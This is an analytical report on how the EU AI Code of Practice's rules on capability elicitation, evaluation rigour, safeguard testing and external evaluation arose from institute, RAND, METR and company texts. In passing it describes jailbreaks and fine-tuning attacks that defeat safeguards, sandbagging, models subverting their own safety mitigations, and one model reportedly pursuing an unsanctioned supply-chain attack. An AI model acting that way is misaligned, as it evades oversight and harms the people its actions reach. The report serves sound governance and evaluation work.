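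AI companies also had their own rules. In its December 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI planned to test models without safeguards that it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. In its October 2024 safety policy revision, Anthropic told its testers to use enough resources to extrapolate to "realistic attackers", who might have scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. It required at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, which is almost exactly METR's first step. Two months later, the Code's second draft referred to the "realistic" capabilities of misuse actors.

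### Did any part of the rule come first from an institute?

The table compares each element with earlier texts from the institutes and elsewhere. A dash means that none of the texts discussed here has a close equivalent.

| Element of the rule | First version of the Code | Earlier institute text | Earlier text from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding | First draft | UK lessons, October 2024 | METR, March 2024 |
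| Tests that match expected use | First draft | US guidelines, July 2024, for red teams only | – |
| Effort compared with a misuse actor's | Second draft | US guidelines, July 2024; UK lessons, October 2024 | Anthropic policy, October 2024 |
| Protection against sandbagging | Second draft | UK lessons, in part | METR, in part |
| Checks for bugs and refusals | Second draft | UK lessons, for refusals only | METR, March 2024 |
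| Target for engineering hours | Second draft, then dropped | – | – |

The comparison with a misuse actor is the best candidate for something the Code took from the US guidelines. METR had already mentioned attackers as a reason to put effort into elicitation, but of these texts, the US guidelines were the first to tell testers to measure their effort against an attacker's. They did so five months before the Code's second draft. At least one of the Code's drafters knew the guidelines well. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of Working Group 4, co-wrote comments on them with Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. This is a documented route from the guidelines to the Code, although a different group, Working Group 2, was responsible for the evaluation rules.

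The similarity in wording still doesn't show that the Code's drafters took the idea from the US guidelines. By December 2024, Anthropic and the UK institute had both published versions of it, and Anthropic's references to realistic attackers are at least as close to the Code's wording as the US text is. The idea is also common in computer security, where people routinely ask which attacker a defence has to withstand, so a drafter with that background could have written the clause without reading any of these documents. The US guidelines may well have helped to make the idea familiar.

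The expected-use floor more likely comes from the structure of the AI Act. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the AI systems companies build with them, so the drafters had to explain how a test of a model should account for those systems. The target for engineering hours, the most distinctive part of any version of the rule, has no precedent in the institutes' guidance. It probably came from the drafters themselves or from someone who commented on the first draft.

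### What companies report about their own elicitation

The Future of Life Institute has compared the requirements of Appendix 3.2 with what eight companies reported about models from 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported relevant methods. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the entry is "Not Mentioned".

Anthropic's account of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most specific. In tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the company used tools, helpful-only versions of the model, and prompts it had revised after studying failures. It gave the model five attempts at long virology questions and, in cyber tests, flexible limits on the length of its work. OpenAI reported using repeated attempts and tools for GPT-5. It also reported using specially trained versions, scaffolding and prompting, but did not specify which evaluations used them.

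Google DeepMind allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts in cyber tests. For machine-learning research tasks, it reported 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Each set totals about 32 hours, so the company varied the length of the runs while keeping the total time nearly constant. This is sensible because whether many short attempts work better than a few long ones may depend on the task.

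These reports show which techniques the three companies used, but not whether they met either floor. To check the first, an outsider would need to know which misuse actors a company had in mind and what it thought they could do, which a list of tools and attempts doesn't show. To check the second, they would need to know about the products the company was planning.

A company marked "Not Mentioned" may still have done elicitation. Meta has not signed the Code, and some of the models, such as DeepSeek's R1, were on the market before the Act's rules applied in August 2025. The entry for xAI is harder to excuse, because xAI did sign the Safety and Security chapter. Signatories report their evaluation results to the AI Office but need not publish those reports in full, so the regulator may know considerably more about these tests than the public does.

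## Scientific rigour and reproducible results

Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour", meaning internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, because a company can draw out all of a model's capabilities and still measure them badly. The closest match to the rule's wording is in a paper by researchers at RAND and a think tank, not in the institutes' work, even though NIST specialises in measurement and the UK institute provides free software for running tests.

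### What the three criteria mean

The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final text defines the criteria roughly as follows:

- Internal validity means that results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test, and free from flaws of method that could undermine them.
- External validity means that testers can use the results as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test.
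- Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results from the same data, techniques, code and conditions, so that they can check the work or improve on it.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model can help people work out why a laboratory experiment failed. It asks the model 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and the model gets 60 right. If the questions are a random sample of those the company could have asked, the standard error of the score is

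√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. If the company had decided beforehand that 65% would be a warning sign, this test could not tell it whether the model had reached that level. With 1,000 questions and the same score, the interval would narrow to between 57% and 63%.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 questions had leaked into the training data with their answers, and the model got all 20 right because of the leak. It then got only 40 of the other 80 right, so its true score is 50%. A longer test would not fix this. If a fifth of 1,000 questions had leaked, the model would still score 60%, and the narrower interval would exclude the true score. An error bar accounts for chance but not for leaked answers, so internal validity depends on dealing with both. The glossary's examples include large samples and canary strings, which are unique markers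 that help developers find test files and keep them out of training data.

Even the corrected 50% may be misleading outside the test. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, and a quarter of its guesses are right, the share of answers it really knows is the x in

x + (1 − x) / 4 = 0.5,

which is one third. A scientist with a failed experiment has no list of four answers to offer, so the model might solve only a third of such problems in practice. It could also do better than that, because the scientist can ask follow-up questions. To show external validity, a company might document how its test differs from real use and how varied the test conditions are.

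The result is reproducible if a second team with the same questions, code and settings also gets a score of about 60. If it gets 45, the company has probably left something out of its report, such as the exact wording of its prompts. But a matching score doesn't prove the first one was right, because the leaked questions would inflate both.

### From an open question to a definition

In the first draft, the European Commission asked for "high scientific rigour" without defining it. Outside experts would validate key results, especially for the most severe risks, and companies would report the uncertainty of their results. The drafters left open how to put rigour into practice and when companies could depart from it.

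The European Commission's second draft supplied definitions of the three criteria and of a fourth, portability, which means that other people can easily run the same test with their own equipment. It also suggested targets for the evaluations that a company uses as evidence in its report on a model:

| Quality | Suggested target |
|---|---|
| High internal and external validity | 75% of evaluations |
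| Reproduced | 50% of evaluations for the highest risk tier |
| Fully portable | 25% of evaluations, or none for small companies |
| Uncertainty reported | 100% of evaluations |

The targets were less clear than the definitions, since someone would still have had to decide which evaluations counted as valid. They were also easy to manipulate. A company with 12 valid evaluations out of 20 would be at 60%, but it could reach 75% by leaving four invalid ones out of its report. It would then meet its target while giving the regulator less information.

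In the third draft, which Digital Watch reproduces, the drafters removed the targets because they were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning the letter of a target could be met but not its purpose. Instead, results that companies reported to the AI Office would need the rigour of a paper accepted by a major machine learning conference or by a journal in the top quarter of its field. The final text dropped this requirement too, and peer review is now only one possible way to show reproducibility.

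As written, the final rule is stricter than the second draft's targets, because every evaluation under Appendix 3 must meet all three criteria. But it contains no number or outside benchmark, so the AI Office will have to judge how large a sample must be and how closely a test must resemble real use.

The drafters dropped portability in the third draft, explaining that reproducibility and a separate measure on sharing tools already covered it. By July they had reduced the sharing measure to a recital, so the second reason no longer held. All that remains of portability is a suggestion that companies could show reproducibility by using public programming interfaces, technical standards and tools.

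### A paper with nearly the same definitions

Four weeks before the second draft, three RAND fellows and a researcher at the think tank Interface published a working paper on evaluation standards. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, called for a permanent group of independent researchers to maintain the EU's standards for testing general-purpose AI (GPAI). They also proposed that evaluations should meet four criteria. The second draft has the same four criteria in the same order, with very similar definitions:

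| Criterion | Paskov and colleagues, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results "represent the truth in the evaluation setting" | Same words | Results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" |
| External validity | Results are a proxy for behaviour "in contexts outside of the evaluation environment" | Same words | Results are a proxy for behaviour "outside the evaluation environment" |
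| Reproducibility | Consistent results from the same "input data, computational methods, code, and evaluation conditions" | Same words | "Techniques" replaces "methods" |
| Portability | Others can "consistently and seamlessly implement and assess" evaluations | Same words | No separate criterion |

The two texts' definitions of internal validity share 16 consecutive words. Their definitions of external validity share 18, apart from the British spelling of "behaviour". The suggested ways to show internal validity also appear in the same order in both texts, from sample sizes and random seeds (numbers that let others repeat a program's random choices) to evidence that test data did not leak into training.

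Two groups writing independently would almost never produce this much identical text. The drafters more likely used the paper by Paskov and colleagues, or an earlier version of it, than a source common to both texts. A common source is possible, since the paper cites earlier work for several of its definitions, but it would have to contain all four criteria in this order and with this wording about AI evaluations.

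The dates fit this explanation. Paskov and colleagues released the paper on 21 November 2024, a week after the first draft and a week before written comments on it were due. They named the Code's working group chairs among their main intended readers. They prepared the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, so they may well have started it before the first draft came out. The drafters could have found the paper themselves, or someone could have sent it to them in response to their question about rigour.

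RAND returned to the subject on 1 May 2025 with *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*. The paper covers internal validity, external validity and reproducibility but not portability, which the Code's drafters had removed in March. By then RAND's researchers seem to have been drawing on the Code as well as supplying ideas for it.

The second draft's measure on rigour does not credit the paper, even though the drafters named RAND's security levels elsewhere in the same draft. Working Group 2 apparently did not always name the texts it used, so for its measures, the original guess of a 30% chance that it would credit a text it borrowed from looks better than the later guess of 50%. With the 30% guess, the probability that the group borrowed from an institute, given the missing credit, is 41% rather than 34%.

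The institutes had little to do with the definitions in the RAND paper. The paper drew on research about evaluation and on standards from other industries, such as EU rules on chemicals and international standards for medical devices. It cited the UK institute, among others, for the point that AI evaluations had no established standards. The institute's clearest contribution was its testing software, which the paper mentioned under portability.

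### Other possible sources

The drafters might have chosen internal and external validity even without the RAND paper. Psychologists have used this distinction since the 1950s, and students in the social sciences learn it in methods courses. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) treats both as basic requirements for any science. That paper came out after the second draft, so it can't be the draft's source, but it shows how ordinary the terms are. If the Code and an institute had shared only these two terms, the overlap would have been very weak evidence of influence.

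Research on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models, is another possible source of the Code's evaluation rules. Anka Reuel, who helped draft the Code as a vice-chair of Working Group 4, was a lead author of *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024). *BetterBench* draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, and scores 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria for a good benchmark. Most of the benchmarks did not report whether differences in scores were statistically significant, and most did not make their results easy to replicate.

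These are two of the problems that the Code's definitions address. Reuel and colleagues also recommended marking test data with a unique identifier, much like the canary strings in the second draft. Paskov and colleagues' criteria do not mention canary strings, but these were already a familiar precaution. *BetterBench* is mainly about building and maintaining a benchmark, while Appendix 3.1 is about how a company carries out its tests. The *BetterBench* criteria also follow the stages of a benchmark's life instead of the two kinds of validity. Reuel may have brought useful knowledge to the drafting, but the Code's wording is much closer to the RAND paper.

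### Inspect and portable tests

Of the four criteria, portability is the one most plausibly linked to an institute. The UK institute released Inspect in May 2024 to make it easier for many groups to develop evaluations, according to its *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. The software divides a test into three parts: a dataset of questions and expected answers, a solver that puts the questions to the model, and a scorer that marks the replies. A tester can therefore run the same questions on another model without rewriting the test, or give the whole test to someone else.

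This is close to the second draft's definition of portability. Companies could show portability by building on open-source standards and keeping their tests as independent of any particular model as possible.

At least some people at the Commission knew about Inspect before drafting started. On 13 September 2024, 17 days before the kick-off plenary, a Commission website on digital public services published Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024). The article suggested that open-source testing tools could help companies comply with the AI Act, and noted that the codes of practice had yet to set out precise evaluation procedures. Its publication does not show that the Code's drafters had Inspect in mind.

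The RAND paper provides a more direct connection. Under portability, Paskov and colleagues gave three examples of existing tools: Inspect; METR's Task Standard, a common format for test tasks; and METR's Vivaria, a platform for running them. They thought a lot of work remained before evaluations were truly portable. Inspect therefore probably contributed to the second draft, but indirectly and as one of three examples.

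The portability criterion could easily have existed without Inspect. METR's tools illustrate it just as well, and Paskov and colleagues based their argument for it partly on the AI Act, which lets companies, the AI Office and independent experts working for the Office test the same model. These groups can check one another's results more easily if their tests run on different systems. The Act also calls for "standardised protocols and tools", and the first draft, published a week before the RAND paper, already asked companies to share their tools. Portability matches the UK institute's work more distinctively than validity does, but the drafters removed it as a separate criterion within three months.

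### Guidance that came after the Code

The institutes have since published much more on rigour, but most of it came too late to influence the Code. The US institute had little advice on statistics to offer when the drafters were writing their definitions. As late as 17 January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page listed only the guidance on misuse risk.

NIST's wider tradition of measurement is much older, and its staff have long tested technologies such as face recognition on data that developers have not seen. The third draft included a similar idea for the highest levels of risk, "sequestered test sets" that independent third parties would withhold from the company. The drafters could have learned this from NIST, but machine learning competitions also use hidden test data, and the final definition of external validity does not include the suggestion. NIST extended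 the practice to general AI models only in 2026, with a voluntary programme that gives developers unseen data for their models to process (Defense One, 2026). The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

CAISI, as the US institute is now called, released its draft guidance on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026, more than a year after the Code's second draft. The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for "validity, transparency, and reproducibility" as "only beginning to emerge". NIST based the draft on its own measurement research and its work with American AI companies. Two of those three terms also appear in Appendix 3.1, but both are standard, so the overlap is not good evidence that CAISI took them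 from the Code.

In February 2026, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues published a more technical report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which compared ways to estimate how well a model would do on a wider range of questions than those in a benchmark. They analysed 22 models on three benchmarks with a type of regression that also estimates how difficult each question is. According to the abstract published by NIST, this measures uncertainty more efficiently than methods without regression. A company could use the technique to show internal validity under the Code, but the Code already required internal validity before the report was published.

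The clearest sign of influence in the other direction, from the Code to the institutes, is from July 2026. That month the International Network, whose members include the EU, the UK and the US, published advice for outside evaluators under its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The advice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), cites Appendix 3 of the Code in a footnote on validity and lists its three criteria. It is only a footnote, though, and the EU's own representatives may have asked for it. The Network named NIST AI 800-2 as the most important document it had built on.

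The Network took its advice on dividing up test data from the UK institute's elicitation protocol. It advises evaluators to explore a model's behaviour on two to five questions, adjust their prompts on 70–80% of the data, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. This makes the final score less precise because it is based on fewer questions. If the company in the earlier example kept 20 of its 80 clean questions for the final score, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, compared with 11 if it used all 80. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and with so few questions the company would do better to write more.

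The Network also recommends established testing software, such as Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. As a member of the Network, the AI Office has endorsed advice that favours Inspect, but this does not show that the AI Office or its contractors use Inspect to test models. If they do, the UK institute is helping the EU to check compliance with the Code, whether or not it helped to shape the rules.

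## Testing whether safeguards work

A model may still be safe to release even if it gives dangerous help once testers have removed its safeguards, provided the safeguards stop the public from getting the same help. Appendix 3.3 of the Code therefore requires Signatories to test their safeguards as well as the underlying model. The appendix first appeared in the final text, about five months after the UK institute published guidance on the same subject. The guidance came out between the second and third drafts, so comparing the earlier and later drafts can show whether the Code moved closer to it.

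### Why a release decision can rest on safeguards

A safeguard test examines a model's refusals, and testers try to get past them as an attacker would. They may use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards, or fine-tuning attacks, which retrain the model so that it stops refusing. In a capability test, refusals are a nuisance because they hide what the model can do.

Some invented numbers show how much can depend on the result. Suppose that 200 people a year try to make a dangerous substance. Without a model 1% of them succeed, and with a model's full help 5% do. If a share *b* of them get past the safeguards, the model causes

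200 × (0.05 − 0.01) × *b* = 8*b*

extra successes a year. With no safeguards that is 8. If only 10% get through, it is 0.8. A company that accepts at most one extra success a year could release this model only because of its safeguards, and only while they stop at least 87.5% of attackers.

Now suppose the company asks 30 skilled testers to attack the safeguards, and three get through. A 10% bypass rate would be acceptable, but with so few testers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. That corresponds to between 0.2 and 2.1 extra successes, so the company cannot tell whether it is within its limit. A weaker model that raised the success rate only from 1% to 1.4% would cause 0.8 extra successes even with no safeguards, so the company wouldn't need to know how well its safeguards work.

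Appendix 3.3, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final text, fits this reasoning. The more a company relies on particular safeguards when it decides that a risk is acceptable, the more broadly and deeply it must test them, "including under adversarial pressure". It must consider how far the safeguards work as planned, how far anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The likelihood of change matters a great deal in the example, because one new jailbreak shared online could easily push the share of successful attackers above 12.5%.

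A company could try to avoid thorough safeguard tests by claiming that its model isn't dangerous even without safeguards. That claim would depend entirely on the company's capability tests, which must meet the Code's rules on elicitation.

Appendix 3.3 does not specify how many people should attack the safeguards, or for how long. The elicitation rule arguably fills part of this gap. It applies to all evaluations under Appendix 3, so testers should be at least as good at getting past safeguards as the misuse actors the company is worried about.

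### From reporting results to testing under attack

Under the first draft, companies would assess risks before and after applying mitigations. They would also report the results of any assessments of how well their safety mitigations worked (Sub-Measure 13.3). The drafters did not explain how to assess this, although they listed red-teaming among their general evaluation methods.

The second draft dropped the separate rule on reporting these results. Instead, companies would compare a model's risk with and without its mitigations, for every systemic risk they had identified, and discuss the mitigations' limits. This comparison is useful but need not include an attack on the mitigations. Without one, a model that refuses every plainly worded request would look safe even if a persistent user could get an answer in ten minutes.

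The third draft, published in March 2025 and reproduced by Digital Watch, introduced tests of robustness. Companies would consider the "effectiveness and robustness" of their mitigations when analysing risks. A recital gave examples of how to check them: red-teaming by people inside or outside the company, automated red-teaming, and bug bounties that pay the public to find weaknesses. The drafters explained many of their other changes, but not this one. They also weakened the comparison from the second draft, which companies would now make only "as appropriate", noting that some mitigations are part of a model's initial training and companies can't simply switch them off.

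The final text is much firmer. Besides Appendix 3.3, Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the company releases the model. This is hardest for models that anyone can download, since users can retrain their own copies. A company must also leave a safety margin in case its safeguards fail. However, the recital now mentions only the importance of "continuously assessing their effectiveness" and no longer gives red-teaming and bug bounties as examples.

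### The UK institute's five steps

The UK institute released its guidance in February 2025, before it changed its name on the 14th. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises it as a process for developers:

1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns its policies into claims that it can test. "Users may not use the model for cyber attacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from doing so". It should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it is making.
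2. **Write a safeguards plan.** This lists system safeguards, which stop people with access from getting harmful output; access safeguards, which keep attackers out altogether; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working over time. Protection against theft of the model is outside the guidance.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can include red-teaming, tests on existing sets of harmful requests, and automated attacks that use AI. The institute considers it important that third parties either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
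4. **Plan regular reassessment.** Safeguards that hold on release day may fail later, as people find new jailbreaks.
5. **Decide whether all this is enough.** The developer writes a justification, shows it to relevant third parties for criticism and, ideally, publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, came with a template of questions for developers to answer. The institute hoped both would help standardise safeguard tests.

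### Did the Code move towards the guidance?

Most of the five steps already had a counterpart in the second draft, so the drafters cannot have taken those parts from the published guidance.

| Step in the UK guidance | Second draft, December 2024 | Later versions of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| State requirements | Companies match mitigations to levels of risk and give reasons | Kept in substance |
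| List safeguards | Companies describe mitigations and their limits | Kept in substance |
| Gather evidence | Companies compare risk with and without mitigations | Third draft adds examples of attack tests; final text requires testing under adversarial pressure |
| Reassess regularly | Companies reassess risks at least every six months | Third draft drops the fixed cycle |
| Justify the decision | Companies link evidence to safety claims by a "clear chain of reasoning" | Kept in substance |

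The Code's next draft, the third, did move towards the guidance on evidence. All three methods in its recital also appear in the institute's third step. But the second draft already included red-teaming and bug bounties, for cybersecurity among other things, so the drafters only had to extend them to safeguards.

A few weeks after the institute recommended regular reassessment, the drafters replaced the six-month cycle with more flexible triggers to avoid creating unnecessary work. The final text requires a company to review its overall safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if its safeguards have become materially less effective. If the drafters had been following the institute's guidance closely, they would probably have kept a fixed schedule for safeguards.

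The wording also differs. The institute separates system, access and maintenance safeguards, while the final text calls them all "safety mitigations" and has no equivalent categories. The second draft shared long runs of identical words with the RAND paper on rigour, but the final text's safeguard provisions have no similar overlap with the institute's work.

The Code's rule is also broader than the guidance, which deals only with people who misuse a model. The Code's four specified risks include loss of control, where the attacker may be the model itself. Measure 5.1 mentions defences against a model's ability to "subvert its other safety mitigations", an idea that cannot have come from guidance on misuse.

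The chairs had also probably written much of the third draft by the time the guidance came out, since they had first planned it for mid-February. But they could have seen the institute's ideas earlier, because the institute consulted AI developers and other organisations while preparing the guidance. That consultation also means that both texts could have drawn on company practice.

### The Act and the companies as sources

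The AI Act already required adversarial testing of models, and a safeguard that works only when nobody attacks it does little to reduce a risk. The drafters could therefore have written Appendix 3.3 without the institutes' influence. But the Act doesn't explain why they added it only in the final text, since they had the same legal requirement to work from when they wrote the first draft.

Company policies on severe AI risks are a stronger rival explanation for the Code's rules on testing safeguards. These policies set out how a company will test for such risks and what safeguards it will use. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's October 2024 version, published four months before the UK guidance, was particularly close to the Code. For its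 more dangerous models, it required red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. It also required monitoring and quick repairs when someone broke a safeguard.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has a similar rule. Before Google releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities to the general public, its reviewers must approve a case for the safeguards, including an assessment of their robustness. Google published this version on 4 February 2025. Like the UK guidance, it came out between the second and third drafts of the code, so a change in the third draft could reflect either document or neither.

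The companies' policies are also a more likely source of the sliding scale than the guidance is. They typically require stronger safeguards, and more evidence that these work, only once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. NIST had also recommended red teams in the US institute's guidelines in July 2024, so attacking a model to find its weak points was not unusual by the time of the first draft.

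The UK guidance may have encouraged the drafters to write a separate rule on safeguards, but it is unlikely to be the main source of its content. Of the institutes' work, an earlier set of test results arguably gave the drafters the most reason to write such a rule. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute reported that all the models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and that some gave harmful answers even when nobody tried to get around their safeguards. The chairs then wrote three drafts that did not require companies to attack their own safeguards.

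### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long relied on them. The second draft's "clear chain of reasoning" between evidence and safety claims describes a safety case without using the term. The final text still requires companies to justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable.

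The UK's AI Security Institute had started publishing on safety cases for AI before that draft. Its research list shows that a post on how to write part of a safety case for cyber capabilities came before its November 2024 joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The timing is consistent with the institute having influenced the draft. But Google was using safety cases by February 2025, and the general method is decades older than the work of either organisation, so a drafter could have learned it in many places.

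A later paper comes closest to the reasoning behind Appendix 3.3. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes an example safety case for misuse safeguards, which the institute wrote with MIT, the AI safety group Redwood Research and the research training programme MATS. In the example, a hypothetical developer has a red team attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort an attacker would need to get past them. Because testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, the developer tests them separately and combines the results.

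It then puts the combined estimate, capability test results and assumptions about who the attackers are into an "uplift model", a fuller version of the calculation at the start of this section. The uplift model estimates how much real-world misuse the safeguards prevent, and therefore whether the remaining risk is below the developer's limit. After release, the developer keeps updating the estimate, for example with a bounty for new jailbreaks, and strengthens the safeguards or restricts the AI model if the risk gets too high.

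The institute offered this as one option among several. A developer could instead argue that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, in which case the safeguards matter much less. The Code allows the same choice in Appendix 3.3 but, unlike the paper, doesn't require a numerical estimate of how much misuse the safeguards prevent.

The post appeared after the institute changed its name in February 2025, too late to have much effect on the third draft, but it could have influenced the final text. Even then, the institute alone would be hard to credit, because some of the authors came from outside government. For this paper, influence from an institute and influence from shared experts are almost the same explanation.

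### How well safeguards hold up

Safeguards have improved since the tests of May 2024, but unevenly. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK institute said it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. For biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later.

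Under Appendix 3.3, neither result would automatically rule out a release. A safeguard that takes seven hours of expert work to break might stop most amateurs, but not a determined group. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, the next person may need only minutes. The company would have to explain which of these attackers its safeguards must stop to justify its decision.

The institute's more recent work also covers models that misbehave without a human attacker. On 23 October 2026, the AI Security Institute published a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software or services the target relies on). The 2025 guidance offers little help with such a case, but the Code's rule on subverted mitigations could cover it. On 12 October, the institute had set out the technical practices it thought AI developers most urgently needed and said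 it would work with industry to develop them. Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires companies to test their safeguards with "at least state-of-the-art techniques", so practices developed through this work could still affect what companies must do.

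## Evaluation by independent outsiders before release

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires a company to have independent external evaluators, as well as its own staff, test its model before release. The AI Act does not require this. The UK and US institutes are an obvious possible source of the rule, since they were testing unreleased models before the drafting began. The second draft contained several features that resemble the institutes' work, but the drafters dropped them from later versions while companies and civil society argued over when outside testing should be compulsory.

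### What the final text requires

Outside evaluators must follow the same rules as the company's own testers, including those on rigour and elicitation. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final text defines outside evaluators as people or organisations that do not depend on the company financially, operationally or managerially, and that reach their conclusions free from its control. They also need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, and proper information security. They must agree to protect any commercially confidential information they need to see.

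A company does not need outside evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The company must not foresee the risk arising in a materially different way, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially affect the risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out or have passed a full risk assessment. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models, but a company will rarely know enough about a rival's closed model.

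In practice, the rule requiring outside evaluators mostly applies to each company's most capable models. If a company releases a large model and later a cheaper version that scores lower on every relevant benchmark, it would need outside evaluators for the large model but probably not for the cheaper one. It would need them again if its next large model scored well above the first.

The other exemption is for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, it can still release the model, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a company that relies on a public call should open the call about eight weeks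 before release.

### How the rule changed between drafts

Under Sub-Measure 17.1 of the European Commission's first draft, companies would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators". The measure had no exemptions, but the drafters asked when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive, who would count as an appropriate evaluator, and how to allow for the industry's immaturity. Under another measure, companies would specify when a release decision would need input or even authorisation from outsiders, including the AI Office.

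The drafters narrowed the rule in Measure 16.1 of the second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024. Companies would need outside assessors for a risk only in either of two situations:

- They could not provide sufficient evidence that the model posed no additional risk beyond that of models already on the EU market.
- They lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk themselves, for example because the assessment required "sensitive national security-relevant information".

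The assessors could be the AI Office or others, "including government bodies". They would need either recognition from the AI Office or enough expertise, security and independence. If a company could not find a qualified assessor after a good-faith effort, it would rely on its own assessment and explain why in its Model Report, the document on a model's risks that it sends to the AI Office.

The third draft, reproduced by Digital Watch, would require companies from 2 November 2025 to use outside assessors for every systemic risk they had identified, unless the model was similar to an existing one or safely derived from it. Companies would have to use their best efforts to find assessors, for example through a public call lasting at least two weeks. The drafters dropped the condition about missing expertise or information.

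This expanded the rule less than it might seem, because the second draft had already put the burden on companies to show that a model added no risk. Stakeholders complained that they didn't know what evidence would be enough, and the third draft listed it. For instance, the new model could score no higher than the earlier one on benchmarks and could have no additional capabilities. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed this version for making it harder for companies to exempt themselves.

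The third draft and the final text are weaker than the second draft in one case. Suppose a model is no more capable than its predecessor, but only a government knows enough to judge whether its answers about weapons are dangerous. The second draft would have required the company to use an outside assessor. Under the later versions, the model is exempt simply because it is similar to its predecessor.

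The drafters made smaller changes in the final text. They removed the grace period and doubled the length of the suggested public call. They also removed the option of choosing an assessor that the AI Office had recognised, so evaluators now qualify only by meeting the criteria.

### What companies and civil society asked for

The drafters explained many of these changes in notes to the second and third drafts. They rarely identified individual organisations, but they did record what companies and other groups wanted:

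| Demand | Who made it | What the drafters did |
|---|---|---|
| Make outside assessment entirely voluntary | Some stakeholders | Refused, but exempted similar models |
| Make outside testing before release mandatory | Other stakeholders | Agreed, with exemptions |
| Avoid a system of approval before release | Providers | Let companies disagree with assessors' recommendations |
| Allow for the shortage of evaluators | Providers and others | Added an exemption after a failed search, and a temporary grace period |
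| Protect trade secrets | Some stakeholders | Let companies refuse evaluators who would not agree to protect them |
| Remove the AI Office as a possible evaluator | Some stakeholders | Stopped naming it, and said companies could choose |

The worry about approval was understandable, because the first draft had mentioned authorisation by outsiders. In the second draft, the drafters stressed that companies would submit outside results only when they released the model, and could reject the recommendations. The final text no longer uses the word "authorisation". Companies now describe whether and how input from outsiders, including governments, affects their release decisions.

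Civil society groups also had some success. Soder and Oueslati (2025) called for outside assessments by default in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, which the think tank Interface published on 20 March 2025, nine days after the third draft. They would have exempted a company only if it found no qualified assessor in a "four-week search". The final text's period of 20 business days equals four weeks, twice as long as the third draft's public call. An Interface researcher had also co-written the paper whose definitions of rigour the drafters had used in December.

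The drafters probably took the longer search from this statement, or from similar comments sent to them directly. The number alone is weaker evidence than shared wording would be, because 20 business days is a round figure that also appears in the Code's rule on testing time. The drafters also kept the exemption for similar models, which Soder and Oueslati's proposal did not include.

Soder and Oueslati based their case for outside testing mainly on rules in other industries. EU law already requires outside checks on medical devices, some machinery and very large online platforms, and they argued that it would be odd to exempt advanced AI models. They also thought that small European companies building products on these models would benefit from independent information about them. They mentioned the UK and US institutes as inspiration for governments that wanted to build up their own testing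 capacity, but not as the reason for requiring outside tests.

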